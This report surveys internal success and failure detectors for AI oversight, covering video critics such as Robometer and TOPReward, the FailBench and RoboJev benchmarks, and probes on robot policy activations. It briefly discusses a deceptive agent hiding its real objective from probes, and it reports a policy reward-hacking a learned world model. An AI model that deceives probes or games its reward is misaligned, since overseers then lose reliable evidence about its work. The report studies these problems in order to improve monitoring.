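# Internal success detectors in AI models and their use for oversight

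## What is an internal success detector, and why would a model have one?

An internal success detector is information inside an AI model that tracks whether an attempt at a task has succeeded or will succeed. It may be in the model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes while producing an output, or in the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. Researchers look for it in models that watch an agent and in models that act as the agent, partly because people overseeing an AI system want evidence about its work beyond the system's own report.

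*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why the evidence needs careful interpretation. A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. In some runs the arm opens the upper drawer instead, a competent movement that fails the task. Robometer, a model that scores robot videos against a written instruction, estimates the probability of success from eight frames of the run. Its average score was 0.64 for successful runs, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 across all runs. So its score depended on whether a drawer opened and hardly at all on which one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one.

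The robot's policy, the network that chooses its movements, does not obviously need to judge how the task went in order to do its job. It may still carry information about which task it is performing. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a different robot policy, π0.5, in 45 runs where a changed instruction triggered a familiar but wrong task. It compared the policy's internal state with the states that ten candidate instructions produce in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match was the task the robot carried out, while comparing the wording alone picked that task in 22. This suggests that the internal state contains information about what the robot is doing, but does not show that it contains information that the robot is doing the wrong thing.

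### Observers, policies and four meanings of a signal

In the broad sense, a success detector is anything that assesses whether an attempt at a task succeeded. The person watching the drawer is one, and so is the simulator's measurement of how far the drawer moved. Robometer is an observer model, which means it watches an agent but doesn't choose the agent's actions. The policy is an acting model, which does choose them. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a common type of acting model for robots that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements.

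A model that observes a task has only the video or transcript, so its judgment can be no better than its view of the scene and its reading of the instruction. An acting model's internal state feeds into its next action, so it may contain plans that aren't visible on camera. But if an acting model opened the upper drawer because it confused the two drawers, it would probably confuse them again when judging the result.

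In either kind of model, a number that goes up when runs go well could mean several things:

- The task is now complete. This is a fact about the present: the middle drawer stands open by 54 mm or it doesn't.
- This attempt will succeed. This is a forecast, and it depends on what the policy does next as well as on where things stand.
- This task is usually easy. The number reflects a success rate and is the same for every attempt at the task.
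- The model is confident. Its output probabilities concentrate on one action or answer, right or wrong.

A robot halfway to the correct drawer has not completed its task, but it may be about to succeed, and this kind of mismatch is very common. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) trained a failure predictor on the activations of OpenVLA, another robot policy. It ranked moments from failing runs above moments from successful ones in about 80 percent of comparisons. They also estimated a point of no return for each failure, after which at most a tenth of simulated continuations recovered. For moments before that point, the predictor ranked correctly in 65 percent of comparisons. Some of the time, then, it was probably detecting failures that were already irreversible rather than forecasting them.

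A predictor can also appear to forecast failure when it only measures task difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that looks up those success rates without examining the runs assigns a higher failure risk to most of the failures than to most of the successes. But it gives all ten attempts at a task the same score, so it can't help decide whether to stop a particular attempt.

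Confidence doesn't guarantee success, because a robot can perform the wrong task fluently. Chen and colleagues report that π0.5, when asked to put a plate on a cabinet, sometimes put a bowl there with a clean grasp. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a failure detector for robot policies, starts from the observation that unfamiliar states don't always lead to failure, and that some failures involve nothing that looks unusual.

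### Two reasons to expect such signals

Training can lead a model to represent success even if the model only observes, as when it learns to predict the next frames of robot videos. A robot that has opened its drawer withdraws its arm, while a robot whose gripper slipped reaches again. A predictor that distinguishes the two situations makes smaller errors, so training favours representing the difference even though the model is never asked to judge success. *Inaccessible information*, an essay by Christiano on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the more general point that a model that predicts what Alice will say next might contain a detailed representation of her thoughts without being able to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 forum proposal, similarly holds that a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, has to model the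 agents in that environment even if its training rewards only accurate prediction. The proposal suggests reading a person's goals out of the world model.

However, training a model to predict rewards it only for distinctions that affect what comes next, and what comes next depends on whether the agent acts as though it has finished. A robot that opened the upper drawer by mistake would presumably withdraw its arm just like a robot that opened the right one. So the prediction argument supports a representation of "this agent is done", which matches "this task is complete" only when the agent is right about whether it has completed the task.

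The argument for acting models goes through the notion of value. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected final reward from that state onward. If reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, value is the probability of success. $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity given that the agent takes action $a$ first. In one standard idealisation, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an agent earns reward and also a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a temperature $\tau$ setting the size of the bonus. The best possible policy $\pi$ in that setting satisfies

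$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}.$$

The log-probability of an action is its value $Q$ minus the state's value, all divided by the temperature $\tau$, so actions that lead to more reward get higher probability. Suppose there are two actions, with $Q$ of 0.9 and 0.5, and $\tau$ is 0.2. The gap of 0.4 becomes a gap of 2 in log-probability, and the policy picks the better action about 88 percent of the time.

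Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use this relation to explain why one might look for value information in a language model, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. They say the relation is motivation, not proof. One reason is that if both $Q$ values in the example above fell by 0.4, to 0.5 and 0.1, the gap between them would stay the same, so the policy would behave identically even though success had become much less likely. Action probabilities in a single state therefore show which actions are better than others, but not the overall level of value.

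The relation gives more information when applied to a whole attempt. Suppose each action leads to one definite next state, as when a language model appends a token, and reward arrives only at the end. Then $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the next state, and each log-probability equals the change in value at that step, divided by $\tau$. Someone who knew $\tau$ and the final reward could add up the log-probabilities and recover the value at the start, so a soft-optimal policy does contain value information. But the sum requires the completed attempt, and this does not imply that the network computes the total at any one moment in a form that another program could read. Real models are also not soft-optimal. And $V$ includes the bonus for variety and assumes optimal play from then on, whereas an overseer wants to know the chance that this particular, imperfect model succeeds.

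*General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a related theorem about world models but does not address value. Researchers have to examine a given network to learn whether it represents its own chances of success.

### Reading an agent's target

*High-level interpretability* (Paul Colognese, 2023), a research agenda posted on the forum LessWrong, proposed looking for something close to a success signal for oversight, which it called internal target information. An agent that picks actions to reach a target has to use information about that target, since otherwise it couldn't tell useful actions from useless ones. That information is inside the agent before the outcome happens, so an overseer who could find and interpret it might learn what the agent is aiming for in time to intervene.

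*Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents*, a follow-up whose author warns that its quality is low, describes two imaginary agents. The first is a thermostat built as a tiny neural network. Its target temperature is stored in the network's constants, where an overseer could read it directly. The second agent plans a mouse's route through a maze. It simulates the result of every plan and scores each result by the negative distance between the mouse and a yellow star. No single number holds this agent's target, so an overseer would have to isolate the scoring function and search for the input that gets the highest score.

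That scoring function is also an internal success detector, because it reaches its maximum of zero exactly when the mouse stands on the star. But it detects success at the agent's own target. In the drawer case, if the policy's effective target is "open whichever drawer moves", a function of this kind would give opening the upper drawer the maximum score. The *Notes* acknowledge a more worrying version of this problem, in which a probe that learns from the outcomes of an already deceptive agent would pick up the objective the agent is pursuing for the time being and miss its real one.

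Two further objections concern whether there is a definite target to find. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that any goal can be described at many levels of detail (winning a tennis match, or winning it within some margin), and that researchers have no general way to tell which description fits. They also distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. The point about detail matters less for success detection than for goal detection, because the instruction comes from outside the model and a simulator can check whether it was carried out. It still applies, though, since Robometer's scores fit "open a drawer" far better than "open the middle drawer". The second objection is based on an experiment with a small agent in a toy open-ended environment. *Searching for Goals* found reflexes that depended on the agent's current goal and that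 the experimenter could partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning about goals that could be redirected. An agent like that can act sensibly without a central evaluation that an overseer could read.

### How a probe works

The usual tool for finding such information is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden states. A hidden state is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer and one position in its input. To build a probe for success, a researcher runs the model on many tasks, records whether each run succeeded, and saves the hidden state at a chosen moment. For a linear probe the failure score is

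$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight per number in it, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the recorded outcomes as well as possible. The model itself stays as it was. Researchers often keep the probe linear on purpose, because a more powerful classifier could work out the answer by itself from raw ingredients in the hidden state.

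Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' procedure for a coding agent is an example of a careful test. They cut each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the agent's turns and took the last token's hidden state, a vector of 2,048 numbers, at four depths in the network. They kept all runs of the same task together, in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise a probe could identify a task from training and predict its usual outcome. They compared the probe with a baseline that used only the length of the run so far, since length alone may help predict failure.

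The researchers also ran controls on the procedure itself. With 2,048 weights, a probe can fit a few hundred runs perfectly even if the outcomes are random, so they shuffled the outcome labels and trained again. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on new tasks. If it does better, outcome information is leaking into the test. A probe trained on random noise instead of hidden states should also do no better than guessing. A probe given a feature that directly encodes the outcome should succeed, which checks that the procedure can find a signal when one exists.

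The standard score for a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Take five runs:

| Run | Outcome | Probe's failure score |
|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 0.9 |
| B | succeeded | 0.7 |
| C | failed | 0.6 |
| D | succeeded | 0.4 |
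| E | succeeded | 0.2 |

Two failures and three successes make six pairs. Run A outranks B, D and E. Run C outranks D and E but not B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. If the five runs came from different tasks, some of those pairs would reflect differences between tasks instead of between attempts. Careful studies therefore separate pooled AUROC, calculated over all runs together, from within-task AUROC, calculated over repeated runs of one task by one model.

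AUROC can also hide a detector's weakness on one kind of failure, because it averages over all pairs of a success and a failure. For a detector that scores success, it is the share of those pairs in which the success scores higher. On drawer runs from the policy that wasn't trained for reward, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but against wrong-drawer runs alone it was 0.539, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Wrong-drawer runs made up about 17 percent of the failures. The rest were mostly runs that got nowhere, which Robometer ranked below successes about 91 percent of the time. These easier failures account for nearly all of the overall score, which is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.91, or roughly 0.85.

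### Information a probe can decode and information the model uses

A high AUROC on new tasks shows that a simple classifier can extract the outcome from the hidden state, but not whether the model uses that information. In Colognese's own maze experiments, probes could read the location of the cheese from a network trained to reach it. In the middle and later layers, they did so better than from a network trained to go to the top-right corner, which fits the theory. But some of the probes also beat the baseline on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, because enough of the maze image survives passing through the layers for a probe to find the cheese.

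A probe's score measures how usable a layer's information is for that kind of classifier, not how much information the layer contains. *High-level interpretability* originally treated the score as a stand-in for the amount of information, but a commenter pointed out that every layer computes its activations from the input, so no layer can contain more information about the cheese than the image does. A success probe on a robot policy might likewise be reading the drawer's position from a camera image that is well preserved in the activations.

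To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers need to change its internal state and see whether its behaviour changes. Chen and colleagues did this with π0.5 by replacing the state that guides its movements, at every step, with one computed from another task. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 runs without the swap. With the swap, the robot no longer completed its original task, and it never completed the new one. The swap was crude because it replaced visual content along with the instruction and cut the policy off from live images. In a narrower test, they held the image fixed and changed only the instruction used to compute the state, and the movements still shifted towards the substituted task. Xu and colleagues tried a comparable test on language models by zeroing out the neurons their value probe relied on.

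Chen and colleagues' result is about which task a policy pursues. An equivalent test for success would alter only the part of the policy's internal state that encodes "this attempt has failed" and check whether the robot tries again. An overseer who just wants an alarm only needs a probe that can decode this information and stays accurate on new tasks. Evidence that the policy uses the information matters for the stronger claim that it responds to its own failures.

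## Can models that watch an agent tell whether it succeeded?

To test a model that only watches, researchers show it the instruction and a recording of the attempt, then compare its judgment with the outcome that a person or a simulator recorded. Accuracy varies widely with the choice of recordings. Several current models are right more than 90% of the time on runs from a single robot arm, but the best are right about 75% of the time on recordings from many laboratories.

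### From fail videos to yes-or-no questions

In *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) studied an early version of the problem that had no instruction. They collected 20,338 clips from YouTube compilations of "fail" videos, such as one of a person who tries to jump off a raft and trips into the sea. Annotators marked the moment when the action stopped going as intended, and typically agreed to within about half a second. The best network found that moment to within one second in 76 percent of clips, compared with 88 percent for a person whose labels the researchers held back and 53 percent for always guessing the most common position. Forecasting was much harder. The network predicted what would be happening 1.5 seconds later with 60 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent.

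A robot's goal comes from its instruction, so a success detector for robots has to understand language as well as video. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) framed success detection as answering a yes-or-no question about a short clip, such as whether the agent successfully placed the cactus left of the sofa. They called this format SuccessVQA. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and produces text), on clips that people had labelled.

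The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50 percent however rare failures are. In six tasks where a robot arm inserted or removed gears, moving to a different camera lowered the accuracy of detectors that engineers had built for those tasks by 11 to 48 points, and lowered Flamingo's by at most 8. New tasks were harder for both kinds of detector. In a simulated house, Flamingo fell from 83 percent on new runs of familiar tasks to 59 percent on unfamiliar tasks, and the purpose-built detector fell to 50 percent. On first-person videos of people doing chores, Flamingo scored 99 percent on its training clips and 62 percent on new ones. Without fine-tuning, it scored close to chance, so if the pretrained model had any information about success, asking it a question didn't reveal it.

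### Reading the probability of one word

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOPReward* that newer vision-language models already have information about how complete a task is, but that it is difficult to get them to express it as a number. In Generative Value Learning (GVL), the method they compare against, a model sees the frames of a run in shuffled order and writes down how complete the task is in each frame. GVL works acceptably with large proprietary models but badly with open ones.

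TOPReward doesn't ask for a number. The researchers take the video up to time $t$ and add a sentence stating that it shows a robot completing the instructed task. They then ask whether the statement is true, and stop where the answer would begin. At that point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and they read off the probability of "True". The reward is its logarithm:

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

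They repeat this for clips that end at evenly spaced moments and rescale the resulting curve so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1. They chose the word "True" because its average probability differed more between successful and failed runs than that of any other token. The method requires no training, but they used outcome labels once, to choose the word.

The main measure is the rank correlation between score and time, which depends only on order. It is 1 if each clip scores higher than the one before, −1 if each scores lower, and near 0 if score and time are unrelated. On 497 successful runs from the researchers' own benchmark, ManiRewardBench, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.942 with TOPReward and 0.316 with GVL. Another open model, Molmo2-8B, reached 0.619 with TOPReward and about zero with GVL. Robometer, a model trained specifically to score robot videos, reached 0.858.

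Some of that gain may come from how the frames are presented. GVL shuffles them, so the model has to work out their order, while TOPReward shows them in order, in clips that get longer as the run goes on.

The result reversed with Gemini-2.5-Pro. TOPReward scored 0.430 and GVL scored 0.572 on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of academic robot data. Chen and colleagues suspect the prompt format, because Gemini's interface adds conversation markers to every prompt. When they added similar markers for Qwen3-VL-8B, its average correlation dropped from 0.945 to 0.500, and Molmo2-8B's dropped from 0.652 to 0.523. These drops make the explanation plausible for Gemini. They are also a problem for the idea that the probability of "True" reveals a settled internal belief, since only the markers changed.

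### Why a score that rises with time is weak evidence

All the runs in the correlation tests were successful. In a successful run, later frames are nearly always closer to completion, so a score that just counted frames would get a perfect correlation. Rescaling makes matters worse because it throws away the level of the score. Here are two invented runs, scored at three moments:

| Run | Probability of "True" | Rescaled reward | Rank correlation with time |
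|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 0.01, 0.20, 0.90 | 0, 0.67, 1 | 1 |
| Fails | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0, 0.63, 1 | 1 |

The model rates the first run as almost certain to have finished the task and the second as almost certain not to have, and the correlation is the same for both.

In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that learning the order of events is different from learning to spot failure. They trained a vision-language model to say which of two frames shows more progress. One version learned only from successful runs, where the later frame is the right answer. It was correct on 89 percent of all test pairs, but its accuracy dropped by 26 percent on pairs that compared a frame from a successful run with one from the same moment in a failed run. Adding failed runs to the training data largely fixed this.

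Besides time order, Chen and colleagues tested whether the scores depended on the instruction. They scored the final videos of 20 tasks under all 20 instructions and rescaled the grid of scores so that every row and column added up to 1. On average, the correct instruction received 0.42 of the weight with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.15 with Robometer and 0.05 by chance. In a second test, on 150 successful runs, the average reward was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006.

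A model that only counted frames would fail this test, so the score clearly depends on the instruction. But the test shows only that the model can tell which task a video is about, not whether the task succeeded, because every video in the second check was of a success. An instruction borrowed from another task will often mention objects or movements that the video doesn't contain, so a model can reject it without judging whether anything was completed. The raw probability also can't serve as a probability of success, because the figure of 0.19 came from videos of completed tasks.

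The most relevant experiment used 150 successful and 129 failed attempts on low-cost LeRobot arms. The researchers built a different score by standardising two measures and adding them. The first is how much the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" grows from the first three clips to the last three. The second is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" when the model sees the whole video. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.965 with a larger version, compared with 0.930 for Robometer. GVL's rank correlation with time, used as a success score, had an AUROC of 0.728. Orderly progress therefore carries some information about success, but much less than the model's answer to a direct question about completion.

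These figures are pooled across tasks, which may matter a lot here. ManiRewardBench has a set of 150 successful LeRobot runs and a separate set of 156 that contains the failures, and only six tasks appear in both. The experiment used 279 runs in total, so most of the successes must have come from outside the second set. Many of the comparisons were therefore probably between a success at one task and a failure at another.

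Chen and colleagues also used the score to train a robot. For each of six tasks they collected 50 demonstrations and gave every step the weight

$$w_t = \min\left(e^{0.2\,(r_t - r_{t-1})},\ 2\right).$$

A step that raises the reward by 3 gets a weight of 1.8, and a step that lowers it by 3 gets 0.55. The policy then learned to imitate the demonstrations, with more emphasis on the steps with higher weights. Over ten trials per task, with credit for partial completion, it scored higher than plain imitation on all six tasks, for a total of 40.7 points out of 60 against 28.7. The largest gaps were three points, such as 10 against 7. A gap that size could easily be luck on one task, but luck is less likely to explain gains on all six. The researchers didn't compare other weightings, so it's hard to say how much of the gain is due to this particular reward. The policy only imitated demonstrations,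 so the experiment doesn't test how reliable the reward would be as a target for reinforcement learning.

### The same question across fourteen sources

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) assembled 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen public sources, twelve real and two simulated, and kept each source's outcome labels. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally. People staged or edited the rest, and a detector can learn to recognise staging instead of failure. The researchers gave thirteen detectors the recording and the instruction and asked whether the task had succeeded.

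The best detector was Gemini 3 Flash, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, got 0.75. Both are general-purpose models with no special training on robots. The five detectors built specifically for robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63. None beat the general-purpose model it was built from, although two came within half a percentage point.

RoboFAC-7B, one of these specialists, shows how a published accuracy can mislead. Its developers reported 80.6 percent accuracy on a test set where about 80 percent of the runs were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored nearly the same. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

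The detectors did worst on contact-intensive assembly, where a person operating the robot had to align, insert or twist parts on a task board. None scored above 0.60, and the average was 0.52. Navasardyan and colleagues think physical contact makes these tasks hard to judge. In a wide shot, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully seated, while an object moved to another bin is easy to see. They reached this view by looking through errors and didn't classify the whole benchmark by type of failure. They also mention that the models might lack knowledge of the particular board.

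An experiment with cropping gives the visual explanation some support. One model, which wasn't told the outcome, picked the region of the image that should show whether the agent had succeeded, and the detector then judged only that region. With Gemini in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong. On assembly, the best result with any version of the technique was 0.65, so a closer view helps a little, but most of the problem remains. Some of the sources also recorded force or sound, which could reveal contact that a camera misses, but the detectors received only the images.

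FailBench's abstract describes a systematic bias towards predicting success when the evidence is ambiguous. In one run, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, a toy ends up at the mouth of a drawer, and Gemma's reasoning raises the question of whether the toy is inside but ends with a verdict of success without settling it. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help, since Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right.

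But the claim rests on an informal reading of a small share of the errors, mostly from this one model. It can't be true of detectors in general, because RoboFAC-7B and a second specialist, ViFailback-8B, answered "failure" to almost everything. The claim has a little numerical support for Gemini, which recognised only 12 of 30 staged kitchen failures in the main evaluation and 17 of 30 in a rerun. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest this may be because most robot videos on the internet show robots succeeding, which seems plausible to me.

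### Why one detector reaches 95 percent

FailBench's 0.77 and TOPReward's AUROC of 0.965 conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different measures and different kinds of recording. FailBench scored yes-or-no verdicts, and a detector with a badly placed threshold can do poorly on those and still have a high AUROC. A third project reports both measures on both kinds of recording.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), an independent researcher's project, fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model on 52,598 episode records. The detector takes ten frames from the main camera and the final frames from any other cameras. Like TOPReward, it reads the answer from token probabilities, here those of "true" and "false". The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The starting model received the same frames as RoboJev, but the two commercial models received only four.

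| Model | 268 held-out runs on the SO-101 arm | 80 of those runs, from two tasks absent from robot training | 459 runs from unseen labs and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2 | 92.5 | 78.2 |
| Its starting model | 88.1 | 91.3 | 79.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 96.3 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9 | 92.5 | 73.9 |

The 95.2 percent comes from a setting similar to RoboJev's training data. That data included 1,388 episodes from the same source, ArmnetBench, recorded in the same physical environment and covering six of the eight test tasks. Chen kept whole recording sessions out of training, so the detector was tested on new runs, but with the same arm and cameras and mostly the same tasks. Fine-tuning added 7 points over all 268 runs but only about 1 point on the two withheld tasks. It produced no measurable improvement on unseen labs and robots.

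Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also did far better on the SO-101 runs than on the others, though Chen hadn't trained them on that arm. The SO-101 runs may be easier to judge. FailBench also drew on ArmnetBench, and on those runs Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.71 and Gemma 0.78. Those models are older, but FailBench's selection was also harder. It took runs only from the most successful of seven policies and balanced successes against failures within each task. Chen's test mixed all seven policies, and a weak policy probably fails in more obvious ways.

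On the unseen labs, RoboJev and Robometer both ranked runs much better than they classified them at a fixed threshold of 0.5. RoboJev had an AUROC of 0.890 but a balanced accuracy of 78.2 percent. The gap was larger for Robometer, which had an AUROC of 0.818 and a balanced accuracy of 59.8 percent. The average difference between RoboJev's predicted probability and the actual success rate also grew, from 3 percentage points on the SO-101 arm to 15 on the unseen labs. RoboJev often gave successes too low a probability, the opposite of the bias that FailBench describes. Anyone using such a detector in a new laboratory would need some labelled runs from that laboratory to set the threshold.

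Sudhakar and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On close comparisons in eight simulated kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 was right 54.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. A smaller model they fine-tuned on successes and failures of the same policy it would judge reached 93.6 percent. It stayed above 91 percent with objects it hadn't seen, but the tasks and policy were the same.

Some recordings don't show whether the agent succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared publicly, and that person couldn't decide the outcome in 65 of them. RoboJev was right on 93 percent of the other 135, but that figure is weak evidence of how a detector would do on everything people upload, because it leaves out about a third of the videos.

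### Video generators and world models

Vision-language models learn to answer questions, so it's natural to ask them whether an agent succeeded, but video generators learn only to produce realistic video. They might still represent how a task is going, as section one's argument about prediction suggests, but there is little direct evidence that they do. The most detailed study is about physical plausibility rather than success, and the clearest success signal in a video model is one that researchers trained into it.

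Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied three video diffusion models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. To see how such a model represents an existing video, they ran the process backwards. At each point the network gives a velocity $v$, the direction in which the noisy video $Z$ should change to become cleaner. Generation adds a small multiple of the velocity, and the reverse process subtracts it:

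$$Z_{\text{earlier}} = Z_{\text{later}} - \Delta t \cdot v(Z_{\text{later}}, t_{\text{later}}).$$

Researchers recorded the hidden states of three video generators as they ran and trained linear probes on them to separate possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On two standard benchmarks, probes on the best of the three generators averaged 81 percent. Probes on V-JEPA 2, a model trained to produce useful representations of video, reached 71 percent. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input got 50 percent, so the generators' own layers must compute the information the probes use.

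The result is limited even as a finding about physics. On IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, all the models scored roughly 55 to 68 percent. The signal also depends on how many steps the researchers use to run the process backwards. With 20 steps instead of 100, one model's accuracy fell from 82 to 57 percent, even though the reconstructed video still looked much the same.

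A probe for physical plausibility doesn't measure whether a robot completed its task. Every genuine recording of a robot is physically possible, including the one where it opens the upper drawer by mistake, so a perfect plausibility probe would give all of them the same score. A generated video might show the middle drawer sliding open before the arm touches it, which is impossible even though the drawer ends up open. A plausibility probe could be useful for discarding generated videos like that one, but it has no access to the instruction the robot was given.

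Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a success detector into a video generator in *World-VLA-Loop*. They started with Cosmos-Predict 2, a world model that takes an image and a sequence of robot actions and generates the video that should follow. They found that it often showed a successful grasp when the actions should have narrowly missed. This is a serious problem for reading success from a generator's internal state, because a detector could read the generator's prediction accurately and still be wrong about whether the actions would succeed.

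They addressed it by collecting near-misses as well as successes, and by adding a reward head, a small network that reads the generator's internal representation of the video and outputs a success score $\hat r_t$. They trained the generator and the head together on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{video}} + \lambda \sum_t (\hat r_t - r_t)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{video}}$ is the usual loss for generating video, $r_t$ is the recorded outcome at each step and $\lambda$ sets how much the outcome counts.

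Given a starting image and a list of actions, the head judged the real outcome correctly in an average of 87 percent of cases across eight tasks, with 50 samples each. Accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 76 to 94 percent. On three of the tasks, Liu and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-8B judge the generated frames. It was right in 84, 58 and 84 percent of cases, compared with 88, 90 and 94 percent for the head. The head had an advantage because, unlike Qwen3-VL-8B, it had been trained on labelled runs of the same tasks.

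Training with the head also improved the videos. The share of generated videos that showed the correct outcome on these tasks was 92, 90 and 90 percent with the head, and 68, 70 and 80 percent without it. So the success labels changed what the generator represents. This is a good reason to train the two together, but it means we can't use the head's accuracy to measure how much information about success the generator contained beforehand. To measure that, researchers would have to leave the original generator unchanged and train only a probe.

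Liu and colleagues then used the generator as a practice environment, with the head supplying the reward. After two rounds, a real robot's success rate rose from 13 to 50 percent at placing a cup on a plate, and from 27 to 53 percent at pushing a cube into a dustpan. In the first round, the policy learned to move in front of the cube, a movement the world model didn't simulate accurately. The researchers call this reward hacking. They reduced it by also training the world model on recordings of the new policy running on the real robot.

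A world model can also serve as an alarm while a robot is working. Foresight, a 2026 system from Zhang and colleagues, monitors the internal representations of a world model that takes the robot's actions as input. Navasardyan and colleagues note that Foresight adapts its alarm threshold as conditions change. Such a monitor has more information than a model that sees only the recording, because it receives the actions before their effects appear on camera. But it may raise false alarms in scenes that are merely unfamiliar.

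## Do robot policies represent their own failures?

A monitor can also use the hidden states of the robot's own policy. Probes on these states usually give failing runs higher failure scores than successful ones, even on tasks the probes weren't trained on. It's less clear that the probes detect a representation of failure, because a failing robot is often also in a situation that was rare in its policy's training.

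### Where a probe reads the policy

A vision-language-action model receives images, an instruction and, typically, the robot's current position. It usually outputs a chunk of movements for the next several timesteps. The robot carries out the first few, then the model plans again from new images. OpenVLA and π0-FAST produce movements as tokens, much as a language model produces words. π0 starts from random numbers and refines them into movements in several passes, a method called flow matching.

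*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) takes vectors from the last hidden layer of these policies, just before the network converts its state into tokens or the next refinement. Each decision produces several vectors, which *SAFE* reduces to one, $e_t$, for example by averaging.

They then plotted the vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together without using outcome labels. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, failing runs from different tasks gathered in one region, which they call the "failure zone". One run entered the zone only after the robot dropped a pot.

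The paper's appendix suggests that this pattern comes from the arm leaving the camera's view, rather than from a general representation of failure. π0-FAST mostly fails on LIBERO when its movements become unstable and the arm ends up in odd positions out of view. Images without an arm in them probably produce similar hidden states whatever the task. OpenVLA's failures instead formed small separate clusters, often where the robot had frozen or was shaking. On a real arm with a more varied set of 13 tasks, the plot showed no clear separation between failures and successes.

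### Two detectors trained on whole-run labels

Gu and colleagues trained two small networks to turn these vectors into a failure score. The per-step network $g$ looks at each moment separately, and its outputs add up over the run:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)).$$

Each step adds between 0 and 1 to the score, so ten steps at 0.1 give a score of 1 and ten steps at 0.6 give 6. The other detector is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step and outputs a single score between 0 and 1.

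The only labels are the outcomes of whole runs. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed run, including the steps before anything went wrong.

The length of a run could also reveal whether the robot succeeded. LIBERO stops a run when the robot succeeds and lets failed runs continue until time runs out, so a detector that only counted steps would be perfect. The researchers removed this advantage by scoring every run of a task at the step where that task's shortest run ended.

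They withheld some tasks from training: three of ten in LIBERO, one of four for each robot in a second simulator, SimplerEnv, and three of 13 on the real arm. The table gives AUROC on the withheld tasks.

| Method | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv | Average of these | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, per-step network | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
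| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Distance to stored hidden states | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Variation in sampled gripper commands | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 | – |
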